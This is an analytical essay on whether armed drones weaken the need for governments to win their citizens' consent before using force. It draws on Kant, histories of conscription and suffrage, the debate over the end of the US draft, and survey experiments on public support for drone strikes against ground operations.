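# Drone warfare as evidence of what happens when states no longer need their citizens' consent

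## What does it mean for a state to need its citizens' consent to fight?

Drone warfare is the use of armed aircraft, vehicles or boats that have nobody on board and are steered by a person from a distance or partly by software. The United States first tried to kill someone with a missile fired from a drone in October 2001, in Afghanistan. It later used drones to strike suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. Critics think that by keeping a government's own soldiers out of danger, drones remove one of the main reasons it has needed to win its citizens' agreement before it fights. Defenders think drones change much less than that. The dispute also interests people who study artificial intelligence (AI), since software might one day reduce a state's need for its people in many other roles.

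Suppose a government wants to destroy a militant camp in a country with which it is not at war. If it sends paratroopers, it needs several dozen volunteers or conscripts who will jump when ordered, and crews to fly them in and stand ready to bring them out. Some may be killed, or captured and shown on television, and the government then has to explain to their families why the camp was their concern. If it sends a drone, a crew thousands of miles away watches the camp for a day, fires two missiles and goes home. Taxpayers have still bought the aircraft, and many people have worked to keep it flying, but no family at home has had to accept a death, and a citizen who follows the news loosely may never hear about the strike.

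The United States has done something close to both in Pakistan. In *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?*, Singer (2012) pointed out that one of President Obama's advisers called the 40-minute commando raid against Osama bin Laden the "gutsiest call" of any recent president, while few people talked about the more than 300 drone strikes there. The comparison is a little unfair, since bin Laden's death would have made headlines however it happened.

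### Formal checks and dependence

Political scientists use the term "domestic constraint" for anything at home that deters or prevents a leader from using force. One kind is formal checks, which are legal and electoral limits such as votes, legislatures and courts. In the United States, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to notify Congress of military operations within 48 hours and to get its authorisation to continue them beyond about 60 days. Another kind is dependence on citizens, or how much a government needs its people's service, obedience, money and work to get what it wants.

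A government may need its citizens' cooperation to fight without needing their formal approval, or the reverse. A dictator who has abolished elections still cannot fight if the conscripts go home. An elected president can be subject to all the formal checks and not be constrained by them. In 2011, American drones kept striking Libya past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, and the White House argued that the law did not apply because no American ground troops took part and no Americans were in serious danger.

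Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens with a say over war would be "very cautious" about starting one, because they would have to fight in it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. Their vote restrains the state only because they bear these costs. Sauer and Schörnig stress in *Killer drones* (2012) that Kant promised only caution. Citizens may well agree to a war of aggression if the costs look acceptable.

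A government depends on its citizens in four ways. It needs some of them to risk their lives as soldiers. It needs those soldiers to obey, because an army that refuses orders, deserts or turns on its rulers is worse than no army. It needs money, through taxes or loans. And it needs the work of people who build and repair weapons, read intelligence and staff the ministries. Kant's list covers lives, money and some of the work, but it leaves out obedience, which probably worries autocrats most. Historians have long argued about how far states came to answer to their citizens because they needed them as soldiers.

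A government can stop depending on its citizens in one way while still depending on them in others, and the United States had begun to do this before it had armed drones. Singer notes that the country no longer has a draft and that less than 0.5 percent of American adults serve on active duty. During the Second World War, 85 million Americans bought $185 billion in war bonds; in the decade before 2012 they bought none. The government still needed money for its wars, but it had stopped raising it in a way that people would notice. Ord (2014), in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, argues that a draft spreads the danger across all classes, including the children of politicians, so abolishing it makes war politically easier.

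Armed drones mainly reduce one of these kinds of dependence, by removing nearly all the danger to the people who carry out the attack. They reduce the other three much less. Sauer and Schörnig cite a journalist's figure of up to 170 people to launch, command, recover and repair a single large drone and process its images. The state must still pay all of them, and the crew must still agree to fire.

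### What an armed drone is

Most of this debate centres on two American aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet describes a system made up of aircraft, a ground control station, a satellite link, and crews to operate and maintain it. A pilot flies the aircraft and a sensor operator handles the cameras and other sensors. A team near the war zone can manage take-off and landing while a crew in the United States flies the mission. According to *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022), if the link fails, the Reaper flies itself to a preset area until the crew regains control.

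It is not obvious who counts as a soldier in this arrangement. The Air Force and the CIA both ran American drone strikes, sometimes jointly. Air Force operators flew the October 2001 mission from a mobile station in the car park of CIA headquarters. The CIA ran the campaign in Pakistan, which put civilian appointees and civilian lawyers in charge of it. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on the timetable.

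A drone of this type is slower and easier to shoot down than a crewed strike aircraft, but it can stay over a target far longer. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) singles out two features of drones, pilot invulnerability and selectivity, which is the ability to find and hit a particular target while sparing the people nearby. Older weapons forced a trade-off between the two. A bomber crew that flew lower to aim better took more risk, whereas shooting down a drone does not kill its operator.

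A cruise missile also has no crew, so the attacker's safety alone cannot explain what is new about drones. But a cruise missile makes one trip to a place that somebody chose beforehand. In 2000 a CIA drone over Afghanistan filmed a man who matched bin Laden's description. The plan was to direct a cruise missile at him, but it would have had to travel hundreds of miles while he stayed put, and no order to attack came. The CIA then asked to put missiles on the drone. An armed drone can wait for a target, and a government can use it week after week. The United States fired cruise missiles at al Qaeda bases in 1998 and soon stopped, but its drone strikes in Pakistan ran for more than a decade.

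Most drones are not autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives examples that show the difference. The drones Ukraine used to attack Russian airfields in June 2025 were semi-autonomous, because operators picked the targets on their screens, though software could keep the drones on course if the radio link dropped. Russia's V2U can reportedly find, choose and hit a target with no operator involved. The difference matters for consent because a semi-autonomous drone still has a crew that could refuse to fire, and an autonomous weapon may not.

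### The critics' chain

The critics' argument starts from casualty sensitivity, the tendency of public support for a military action to fall when a country's own soldiers die or may die. Sauer and Schörnig add that a public will put up with heavy losses if it believes its survival is at stake, but has much less patience with them in "wars of choice", such as humanitarian interventions. So a weapon that keeps a country's own soldiers from dying matters most in the optional wars that democracies now tend to fight.

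The next step in the argument is that losing an aircraft draws less public attention when no pilot is aboard. In June 2011 Libyan forces shot down an unmanned American Navy helicopter, and Singer observes that the story did not make the next day's newspapers. Walsh and Schulzke compare two losses in Bosnia in 1995. After the enemy shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, he evaded capture for six days, and his rescue became a major media event. The loss of a Predator that August drew little notice. But these examples concern lost aircraft, and people could be indifferent to the loss of a drone and still care about the war it was flying in.

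Less attention also means less electoral risk. Singer thinks that politicians stop treating war as a grave decision when they can avoid sending condolence letters and the effect those letters have on voters. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps described this as a moral hazard in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, a July 2012 essay for The Stone, a *New York Times* philosophy forum. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears the harm. Here much of the harm falls on people who live under the strikes and cannot vote in the attacker's elections. Kaag and Kreps expected drone wars to cause little "domestic blowback" and thought they could therefore go on indefinitely. In their book *Drone Warfare* (2014), they added that neither Congress nor the courts had supervised the strikes adequately. They saw this as a loophole in democratic peace theory, the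 body of work, much of it inspired by Kant, on why democracies almost never fight one another.

Using force then becomes easier, and so more frequent. Sauer and Schörnig expect leaders to back missions that they would have turned down if the expected losses were higher. Walsh and Schulzke connect this to the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. If each would lose 10 by fighting, the attacker will settle for anything above 40 and the defender will give up anything below 60, a range of 20. If drones cut the attacker's losses to 2, the attacker wants at least 48 and the range shrinks to 12. Peace is still possible, but the two sides have less room to misjudge each other. The model fits two governments better than it fits a government and a militant group, which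 seldom negotiate.

A person can accept this whole chain of reasoning and still approve of the strikes. Singer supported most of them but objected to how little anyone had to decide. Sauer and Schörnig also suspect that the attraction between democracies and drones runs both ways. They counted 24 democracies among the 34 countries that held medium or heavy drones in 2011, though wealth might explain part of that.

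### The defenders' reply

Defenders answer that none of this began with drones. Brooks (2013), in *Drones and Cognitive Dissonance*, argues that drones raise no issue that bombing, guns or bows had not already raised. A church council in 1139 reportedly condemned archers and crossbowmen, at least when they shot at Christians. Britain used aircraft against rebels in northern Iraq in the 1920s. NATO pilots over Yugoslavia stayed high enough to avoid Serbian anti-aircraft fire, which made their strikes somewhat less accurate. On this view, drones continue a long move towards low-risk air power. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* traces many of the public's worries to warfare in general, and often to air warfare. Brookings' *Drones Are a Challenge and an Opportunity*, a reply to the peace scholar David Cortright, argues that he objects to drones chiefly because they make military force effective,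 even though they protect civilians better.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks drones are unique, but a weaker one to the claim that states are tempted to use force when it has fewer drawbacks. Brooks concedes most of that claim. She thinks drones reduce the perceived drawbacks of force in three ways: they are cheaper to buy (about $4.5 million for a Predator against $47 million for an F-16 fighter), they spare the government political trouble at home, and they kill fewer civilians by accident. Ord argues that every new weapon reduces the drawbacks of war for the country that first fields it, since otherwise that country would not bother. He says the same of battlefield medicine: ambulances and blood transfusions save soldiers, and have therefore probably led to somewhat more war. He thinks the argument about drones largely holds, but that people apply it only to technologies they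 already find sinister. He adds that the effect may fade once the other side has the weapon too.

Some critics have in effect accepted the point about air power and broadened their criticism beyond drones. *The Remote Warfare Paradox*, published by E-International Relations, makes the same charge against air strikes, special forces, private contractors and trainers who help local forces do the fighting. In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises a different doubt. He suggests that if drones do make war easier, the reason may lie in the complexities of domestic and international politics and have little to do with casualties, in which case the critics would be wrong about the cause.

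### The evidence each step needs

*The Drones and Democracy Debate* (2015) recounts that the political scientist Charli Carpenter challenged Singer soon after his essay appeared. She wanted concrete evidence for two claims that need different kinds of proof: that stand-off weapons make conflict more likely, and that more conflict damages democracy.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What could mislead |
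|---|---|---|
| No casualties, so more support or less opposition | People's views of the same mission with and without soldiers at risk | People may like drones for their accuracy |
| Less public attention | News coverage and public knowledge of similar crewed and uncrewed operations | Governments keep many drone strikes secret |
| Less electoral risk | Signs that voters and legislators punish leaders less for drone strikes | Voters may back a leader for unrelated reasons |
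| Easier and more frequent force | States' use of force before and after they get drones, and beside similar states without them | States that expect to fight are likelier to buy drones |

Ordinary opinion polls do not help much, even with the first step. Walsh and Schulzke list 13 American polls from 2012 and 2013, and in every one a majority backed drone strikes, from 53 to 83 percent. The polls do not show whether people liked the safety of the crews, the accuracy, or simply the idea of killing terrorists. To separate these reasons, researchers use survey experiments, giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and comparing their answers.

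The last step is the hardest because it requires guessing what a government would have done without drones. Ord asks what drones replace, and the answer differs from case to case. If a drone replaces a bomber or raid that the government would have ordered anyway, the number of drone strikes rises but the government's willingness to use force doesn't. The German analyst Peter Rudolf writes in *Killing by Drones* that without drones, Washington would hardly have gone to the trouble of sending teams to arrest or kill the people it targeted in Yemen. Brooks is unsure that the United States would have joined the war in Libya without them.

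## Did states answer to citizens because they needed them as soldiers?

How much drones changed depends on how much governments needed their citizens' consent before drones existed. Many historians and political scientists think governments once needed it badly, because war took men and money that rulers could not simply seize. In their view, rulers conceded parliaments and the vote partly in exchange for soldiers and taxes. If governments no longer need that consent, the effects could extend well beyond decisions about war.

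### The bargain

A king whose neighbour is raising a larger army needs recruits, and silver to feed and arm them. He can try to take both by force, but peasants hide their grain, merchants send their money abroad, and unwilling soldiers desert. Asking is often easier, but the people he asks can then demand something in return, such as a say over taxes or, much later, the right to vote. If he refuses, he may lose to a neighbour who agreed. He also has a reason to keep his word after the war, since he will need the same people in the next one.

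The need for soldiers makes a ruler answer to the people only if he cannot fight without them and they can refuse to serve. A king who owns silver mines and can hire foreign troops does not need his subjects' consent, and serfs who cannot leave the land have little power to refuse.

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known version of this argument in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Rulers who prepared for war had to build offices to count people, tax them and supply armies, and the more they took, the more resistance they met. They settled it partly with concessions, which later grew into representative bodies and citizens' rights, though few rulers intended this. Outcomes varied, since rulers in rich trading regions had to deal with merchants who controlled the money, while Russian rulers got men and grain through landlords and gave the serfs almost nothing in return.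 The claim that war built up the state has wide support. *Cliometric Approaches to War*, Eloranta and Hoffman's review of the economic history of war, concludes that new ways of raising money and stronger administrations were a key part of Europe's military rise.

The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that a ruler who sought an assembly's agreement to a tax could collect more than one who imposed it. She applied similar reasoning to conscription in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), arguing that people are more willing to serve if they trust the government and believe that everyone else will serve too. She called this contingent consent. Letting rich men pay for substitutes undermines that belief, so a government that needs a very large army has a reason to make service universal.

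*Forged Through Fire*, Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's 2017 history that starts with Athens and Rome, connects the bargain to weapons. Medieval heavy cavalry needed few peasants, so aristocrats kept power to themselves. Guns later gave the advantage to large bodies of infantry, yet monarchs and landowners held on to power for centuries more. The book argues that ordinary people won broad rights only with the mass wars that began in the eighteenth century. It gives a late example from the United States, where the armed forces did not actively recruit black soldiers until a severe shortage midway through the Second World War, and where African Americans afterwards became a more valued group of voters. In a passage quoted on Marginal Revolution, the book limits this effect to a "Goldilocks zone" of countries that already had working administrations and fought wars they could survive only by mobilising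 everyone.

They therefore ask whether the alliance between property owners and the voting masses will hold once the masses matter less to national defence. They think drones have begun to reduce the need for soldiers, and with it politicians' incentive to listen to voters. In NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, Ferejohn says he worries that democracy may atrophy unless governments need ordinary people for some large endeavour, not necessarily war.

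### When armies grew and shrank

If citizens won the vote because states needed mass armies, the timing of those armies matters. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measured the size of 13 great powers' armies between 1600 and 2000, using only the years in which each power was at war.

| Century | Average army of a great power at war | Average share of its population |
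|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

"Technology and the Era of the Mass Army" attributes the growth of armies to the railway. Before it, an army had to live off the surrounding land or haul food by wagon, and a force of millions would soon have starved. The paper finds that wartime armies were about two million men larger after 1859, the year France first made major use of trains in a war. It finds no comparable jump after 1789, although many scholars date mass warfare to the French Revolution. Universal conscription also mostly came after the railway. France had conscripted men in some years of the seventeenth century, but as late as 1905 its laws still let certain groups avoid service.

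After 1970, when modern cruise missiles appeared, the share of the population in uniform fell back to roughly its level before 1859. Onorato and his co-authors infer that governments want fewer soldiers when they can deliver explosives precisely from a distance. The evidence for this half of their argument is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970, they had nuclear weapons by then, and the countries that bought cruise missiles may have differed from the rest in other ways.

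The mass army lasted little more than a century, and much of the bargaining that Tilly and Levi describe came earlier, when money was the scarce resource. About half the soldiers of the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic were foreigners. In several battles late in the Thirty Years War, foreigners made up more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command. These governments needed taxpayers and lenders more than they needed their own people as soldiers.

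### Mass armies without votes, and votes without mass armies

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the link between conscription and the vote. It covered 1,371 country-years since the early nineteenth century, all those with available data in which some men still lacked the vote, and found 47 occasions on which a government extended suffrage to a new class of men. In a given year, a country without conscription had about a 1.5 percent chance of extending suffrage, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime.

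Governments may have extended the vote to reward men for the risk they were taking, or because they feared armed men coming home with a grievance. Fear should lead to wider democratic reform soon after a war, when the soldiers are back, but the researchers found no such effect. They also found that conscription did not make women's suffrage more likely, which fits the idea that governments were rewarding the men they had conscripted. The study covers only 47 extensions, so a few countries could have a large influence on the result, but it held up when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between countries.

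The same study found limits to the bargain. Conscription had no detectable effect on whether a country became a democracy, and it did not protect democracies from military coups. Conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973. The German Empire had conscription and let all men over 25 vote for its parliament from 1871, but its chancellor answered to the emperor. Japan introduced universal conscription in 1873 but universal male suffrage only in 1925. The Soviet Union and communist China raised enormous armies without letting citizens vote their leaders out. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth reply that dictatorships can mobilise an army but cannot win a world war with it. Hitler's defeat fits this claim better than Stalin's victory does.

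Many democracies extended the vote without having a mass army. Britain widened its electorate in 1867 and 1884 with a volunteer army and did not conscript until 1916, when most men could already vote. India has been a democracy for most of its independent history and has never had a draft. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. *Determinants of Military Conscription* (Asal, Conrad and Toronto, 2016) found that democracies are less likely than other states to use conscription. The need for soldiers seems to have won men the vote at particular moments, in countries already under other pressure to extend it.

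Some scholars think war does democracies more harm than good. James Madison warned in 1795 that war brings armies, debts and taxes, which rulers use to dominate the many. Crawford and Lutz (2025), in *Long War & the Erosion of Democratic Culture*, extend his argument to the United States after 2001. They think permanent war kept people afraid, and that this fear weakened trust and tolerance of opponents. On their view, a country that needs fewer soldiers might be better off, as long as it also fights less. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth fear that it won't. Most Western European countries ended or suspended conscription after the Cold War, and all of them still hold free elections, though a slow decline of the kind Ferejohn has in mind might take longer to show.

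### How the United States stopped asking

The American draft had never reached everyone. More than 11 million draft-age Americans served between August 1964 and March 1973, and about a fifth of them were draftees. Of eligible men, 57 percent legally avoided service. The burden also fell unevenly, in a way that suited politicians. Until late 1969, local boards chose whom to draft, and during that time counties with uncompetitive elections had 32 percent more deaths than counties with competitive ones, according to Atkinson et al. The gap disappeared after a national lottery replaced the boards' choices. If the gap arose because the government was shielding the voters it most needed to keep, then the government did feel constrained by voters but had found a way around the constraint.

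The United States ended the draft in January 1973. It still needed soldiers, but now it had to pay people to enlist. The Quincy Institute's *Biden must rethink the American way of war* puts bonuses at up to $40,000 for a first enlistment and $81,000 for re-enlisting. Even after lowering its recruitment target and some of its standards, the Army fell 7,600 recruits short in 2018. In a 2015 survey, 85 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they probably or definitely would not enlist even if the country needed them, while a majority of the same group supported using force against terrorism. Most could comfortably hold both views because so few of them had to serve.

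Besides giving up war bonds, Washington stopped raising taxes to pay for its wars. Mass warfare had once pushed taxes up, especially for the rich. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage explain this as compensation: if poor men were risking their lives, rich men should at least pay. During Vietnam, Congress still passed a 10 percent income surtax to help pay for the war. In 2003 it cut taxes two months after the invasion of Iraq, and the government borrowed to fight there and in Afghanistan. Taxpayers will eventually repay those loans with interest, but the delay probably helps sustain public support. In survey experiments in the United States and Britain, Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found that people supported a war less when it was funded by taxes than when it was funded by borrowing.

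### Does a draft make people and leaders more careful?

In survey experiments, Americans support a war less when it would require a draft. Levendusky and Horowitz (2010), in *Drafting Support for War*, had some people read about a war that conscripts would fight and others about the same war with volunteers. The draft lowered support, and it did so again in a different setting. They attributed the drop to self-interest. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, used two scenarios, a threatened North Korean invasion of the South and a terrorist attack on an American base abroad. In the Korean scenario the draft significantly lowered support only among Democrats, while in the terrorism scenario it lowered support in both parties. Telling Democrats that the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally restored some of their support.

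But self-interest may not be why a draft lowers support for war. Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner (2022), in *Citizens to Soldiers*, asked people how likely the war was to affect them personally, and the answers did not predict their support. Calling up the reserves did not reduce support either, although it also disrupts ordinary lives. People who expected more casualties were less supportive, but neither expected personal effects nor expected casualties explained most of the difference in support between a draft and a volunteer force. Many people may think it wrong to force someone to fight in a war that is not a matter of survival. If so, the move to volunteers in 1973 already removed much of the public's objection, and drones could remove only the part that concerns casualties.

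Politicians respond to personal risk too. Eoin McGuirk, Nathaniel Hilger and Nicholas Miller studied 248 roll-call votes on conscription in the US Congress, according to *Politicians are more likely to support conscription* (2023). Legislators with sons of draft age were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for the draft than legislators with daughters of the same age. Average support was about 58 percent, according to Tufts Now's *How Personal Interest Sways Politicians' Votes* (2024), so the effect is large enough to change the result of a close vote. The evidence is unusually clean because nobody chooses the sex of a child. But the votes concerned how to man wars, most of which the country had already entered, and legislators who balk at drafting their own sons might still vote to start a war.

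Researchers disagree about whether a draft makes governments more careful with soldiers' lives. *Shouldering the Soldiering* (Vasquez, 2005) found that democracies with conscripts suffer fewer combat casualties than democracies with volunteers, using statistical models that account for the fact that countries do not enter conflicts at random. Vasquez argues that conscripts' families include people with political influence, who press the government to limit losses. *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties* (Horowitz, Simpson and Stam, 2011) found the opposite, that volunteer armies suffer far fewer casualties than conscript armies. Different samples may explain part of the disagreement. The 2011 paper covers full-scale wars between states, where training matters a great deal. Vasquez's theory concerns military disputes more generally, and a government worried about casualties can back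 out of many of those early.

The question most relevant to drones is whether countries with conscription start fewer conflicts. In *Drafting restraint*, Margulies (2024) counted how often 177 states began military disputes with other states, from threats to open fighting, between 1816 and 2011. Conscription by itself made no difference. States with a larger share of their population in the military started more disputes. States with conscripts used force less often than those with volunteers only when about 4 percent or more of the population was serving, a level few countries ever reach. His model estimates that the United States has a 22 percent chance of starting a dispute involving force in a given year, and would have a 24.5 percent chance if it brought back the draft, but the margins of error overlap almost entirely.

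Earlier studies had reached conflicting results, and not everyone accepts Margulies's null result. Crain and Crain (2023), in *Military Conscription and Armed Conflicts*, used four decades of data and estimated that conscription cuts the chance of an armed conflict by about half. Margulies covers a much longer period and includes smaller clashes. However, he acknowledges that his method is biased against finding restraint, because states that face dangerous neighbours are likelier both to draft their citizens and to fight. A draft could therefore make a government somewhat more cautious without the effect showing up in the averages. His study is still strong evidence against the claim that conscription reliably keeps the peace.

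### Cheap wars for the median voter

The public can dislike the draft without disliking war, and the political scientist Jonathan Caverley built a theory on that difference in *Democratic Militarism* (2014). He asks what a war costs the median voter, the person in the middle whose support a majority needs.

A country can produce military power with people or with machines. When it drafts people, the median voter's family faces the same danger as any other. When it buys machines, families pay through taxes, and those with higher incomes pay more. Suppose a weapons programme costs an average of $1,000 per taxpayer and is funded by a flat tax on income. If the average income is $80,000 and the median is $50,000, the median voter pays $625 for the same protection as everyone else. She will therefore want more of it than she would if she paid the average $1,000. Her discount is larger when incomes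 are more unequal or the rich are taxed more steeply.

Caverley concludes that voters in unequal democracies will favour expensive, machine-heavy armed forces and will support using them for smaller gains and at worse odds of winning. He argues that in Vietnam the Johnson administration relied on firepower partly because voters preferred spending money to risking soldiers, even though patrols and policing by large numbers of troops might have worked better against insurgents.

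Caverley's argument is more pessimistic than Kaag and Kreps's argument about moral hazard. If voters ignored wars only because the wars barely affected them, better information and a firmer Congress would help. But if Caverley is right, well-informed voters would still choose the cheap war, and elections would make such wars more likely.

The theory assumes that politicians follow the median voter. If they listen more to wealthy people, who pay most of the bill, the temptation is weaker. The theory also assumes that voters know roughly what they pay, and borrowing makes that hard because nobody knows whose taxes will repay the debt. But borrowing probably strengthens the theory's conclusion, since it lowers the price everyone sees now.

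### Bringing back the draft

After the invasion of Iraq, Representative Charles Rangel of New York called for a new draft. He argued that President Bush would never have invaded if members of Congress and the administration had thought that young people from their own communities would be in danger. *Universal Conscription as Technology Policy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes a similar case with drones in mind. It accepts the drone critics' main point but expects development of such weapons to continue, so it argues that the country needs another source of caution, which a draft that put every family at some risk would supply. It also argues that the armed forces need people with technical skills who would never volunteer, and that politicians have lost touch with military life. At the time of writing, only 19 percent of members of Congress had served, compared with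 77 percent in the late 1970s.

But if drones and a few specialists do the fighting, a draftee is hardly in more danger than a volunteer at a desk. The paper answers that an enemy with a long reach might strike soldiers wherever they are. That could be true in a war with a major power, but the risk does little to deter strikes on a militant group.

Others object to the draft on principle. *News Flash* (The National Interest, 2011) argues that the United States should fight far fewer wars but still rejects the draft, on the grounds that no right is more basic than the right not to kill for one's state. *Were Wars Bloodier and Longer When We Had Conscription?* (The American Conservative) endorses a historical objection, that the United States fought longer and deadlier wars with a draft than without one, and that the draft did not keep it out of wars of choice. Korea and Vietnam are strong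 examples, though many other things changed after the draft ended in 1973, including the weapons and the enemies. *No, Bringing Back the Draft Would Not Stop US Warmongering* (Jacobs, 2026) goes further and argues that a draft makes war easier because it gives the government a ready supply of soldiers. It responds to new calls for conscription, made at a time when officials planned to register all 18-year-olds automatically.

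Supporters of a draft also have to say what kind they want. In Kriner and Shen's experiments, support for war fell furthest when the draft was unfair. Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support* calls this finding troubling because the draft most likely to discourage a war is one that few people would defend.

### Where drones came in

The United States had ended the draft 28 years before its first drone strike in 2001, and its pilots could already bomb at little risk, as they had over Yugoslavia. Most of the shift away from needing citizens to agree to each war, which critics sometimes attribute to drones, therefore came earlier. The evidence that a draft ever held governments back is also mixed.

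A study that compares drone strikes with strikes by volunteer pilots measures only the last part of a much longer decline in the risk to soldiers, so it may well find a small effect. That would leave open whether governments behaved differently when they needed millions of soldiers. Israel, Turkey and Russia also use armed drones, but they kept conscription. Their governments still have to worry about conscripts' families, so sending a drone may spare them more trouble at home than it spares a US president.

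## Are citizens readier to support force when no soldiers are at risk?

Critics of drones start from the premise that people accept an attack more readily when none of their own soldiers can die in it. Polls appear to support this. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Opinion on Civilian Casualties in the War on Terror*, 77 percent of Americans in 2015 favoured air strikes on terrorist training camps, while 60 percent favoured using ground troops. But respondents may have expected air strikes to be over in a night and ground troops to mean another war like Iraq. Many air strikes also use piloted aircraft, so the poll is a poor guide to opinion on drones in particular.

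Survey experiments come closer to answering the question, and most find that people somewhat prefer drones to ground troops. Researchers disagree about why, which matters because the critics' claim is specifically about soldiers' lives.

### What deaths do to support for a war

Research on casualty sensitivity goes back to the political scientist John Mueller, who compared polls with casualty figures from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In both wars, support fell as American losses rose, steeply at first and then more slowly. Walsh and Schulzke, who review this work, suggest that people weakly committed to the war give up on it early, while those who remain can tolerate more deaths. Mueller later saw the same pattern in the Iraq war, where support fell faster.

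The sociologist James Burk found that public support for the American mission in Somalia had already dropped before eighteen American soldiers died in one battle in Mogadishu in 1993. The United States withdrew soon after the battle, and Somalia became the standard example of a public that would not tolerate losses. Burk also found that Americans became more willing to fight in Lebanon after the bombing of the Marine barracks there.

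Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that people care about losses but care more about winning. In their experiments on an imagined intervention in Yemen, fairly good prospects of success were enough to sustain support until casualties became quite high. They also found that in eight rounds of surveys, fewer than 5 percent of people said they judged progress by the number of American casualties. This suggests that people don't simply define success as few American deaths, which would make the two explanations the same. *Casualty Sensitivity in Wartime* agrees that success matters but argues that a just cause matters more.

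Adam Berinsky thinks most people mainly follow the politicians of their own party rather than weigh any of this for themselves. He and James Druckman also raised the possibility that people expect to win a war because they already support it. Gelpi answered with an experiment in which good or bad news stories from Iraq changed people's views, although their party still affected what they thought at the start.

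These theories make different predictions about drones. If Mueller is right, drones remove the main cause of falling support for a war. If Gelpi and his colleagues are right, drones should make less difference, because the public already tolerates losses in a war it expects to win. Drones should then increase support most when victory looks unlikely. If Berinsky is right, drones will change public opinion mainly by changing what politicians are willing to back.

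### An attack on camps in Yemen

Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Participants read a mock news story about al Qaeda bases in Yemen, which said that the group had recently tried to bomb an American airliner and that Yemen's government could not stop the militants. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read about one of three American plans to attack the bases: a drone strike, which would put no American personnel at risk; bombing from aeroplanes, which the militants were thought unable to attack; or an assault by paratroopers. People rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". They also estimated how likely the attack was to succeed, to kill American soldiers and to kill civilians.

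The researchers did this twice, about a month apart. One sample was 1,000 adults from the polling company YouGov, representative of the American population. The other was 1,202 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The Mechanical Turk participants were younger, better educated and more often Democrats. The researchers also registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to look for a convenient result afterwards.

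Many people in all three groups favoured the attack. Support was higher for drones than for paratroopers in both samples, but not detectably higher than for crewed aircraft.

In the book's representative sample, the odds ratio for choosing the strongest level of support was 0.72 for paratroopers compared with drones, after adjusting for age, party and other traits. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40 percent of the people who read about drones chose the strongest level of support, their odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying 0.67 by 0.72 gives odds of 0.48 for paratroopers, so about 32 percent would choose that level, roughly 8 percentage points fewer than for drones.

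| Sample and adjustments | Odds ratio | Strong support for paratroopers, if 40% for drones |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, none | 0.79 | 34% |
| YouGov, age, party and other traits | 0.72 | 32% |
| Mechanical Turk, same traits | 0.63 | 30% |
| Mechanical Turk, more traits | 0.65 | 30% |

Walsh and Schulzke write that people who read about ground troops were "28 percent less likely" to give the fullest support, but the ratio of 0.72 means that their odds of doing so were 28 percent lower. A reader who applied the 28 percent to the share would expect it to fall from 40 to 29 percent, which overestimates the effect. The estimate is also rough, because the book's margin of error allows a loss of anywhere from about 1 to about 14 percentage points.

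The researchers think that fear for soldiers explains the gap. People who read about paratroopers expected more American deaths than the others did, but the kind of attack made no difference to how likely they thought it was to succeed or to kill civilians. However, the story had told the drone group that no American would be in danger, so the researchers may have prompted the concern that they then measured. They answer that people also preferred drones to ground troops in an earlier experiment, which asked them to judge attack plans with many features varied at random and did not mention soldiers' safety. Both Democrats and Republicans in that experiment preferred drones, although Republicans were more supportive of force in general.

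Public support for using drones and crewed aircraft is nearly equal, which makes it hard to blame drones in particular. Walsh and Schulzke think Americans see all air war as fairly safe, because their pilots have faced weak air defences for decades and usually come home even when shot down. If so, the political temptation to use force comes from fighting enemies who pose little threat to pilots. Support might differ more in a war in which a strong air force shot down American pilots every week, but today's slow drones would also do badly in such a war.

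### Does the goal matter more than the weapon?

Sauer and Schörnig expected drones to matter most in "wars of choice". Walsh and Schulzke tested how a mission's purpose affects support by describing missions with four different purposes: fighting terrorists, restraining a hostile state, helping a foreign government against its internal enemies, and stopping atrocities.

Fighting terrorists was the most popular goal whichever weapon the United States used, and humanitarian intervention the least. People supported using drones more than ground troops, and for some goals more than crewed aircraft. But removing the risk to soldiers did not make humanitarian missions popular, which suggests that many people oppose them for other reasons, such as doubt that they serve the country. Depending on the goal, roughly 20 to 40 percent of people opposed even a drone attack.

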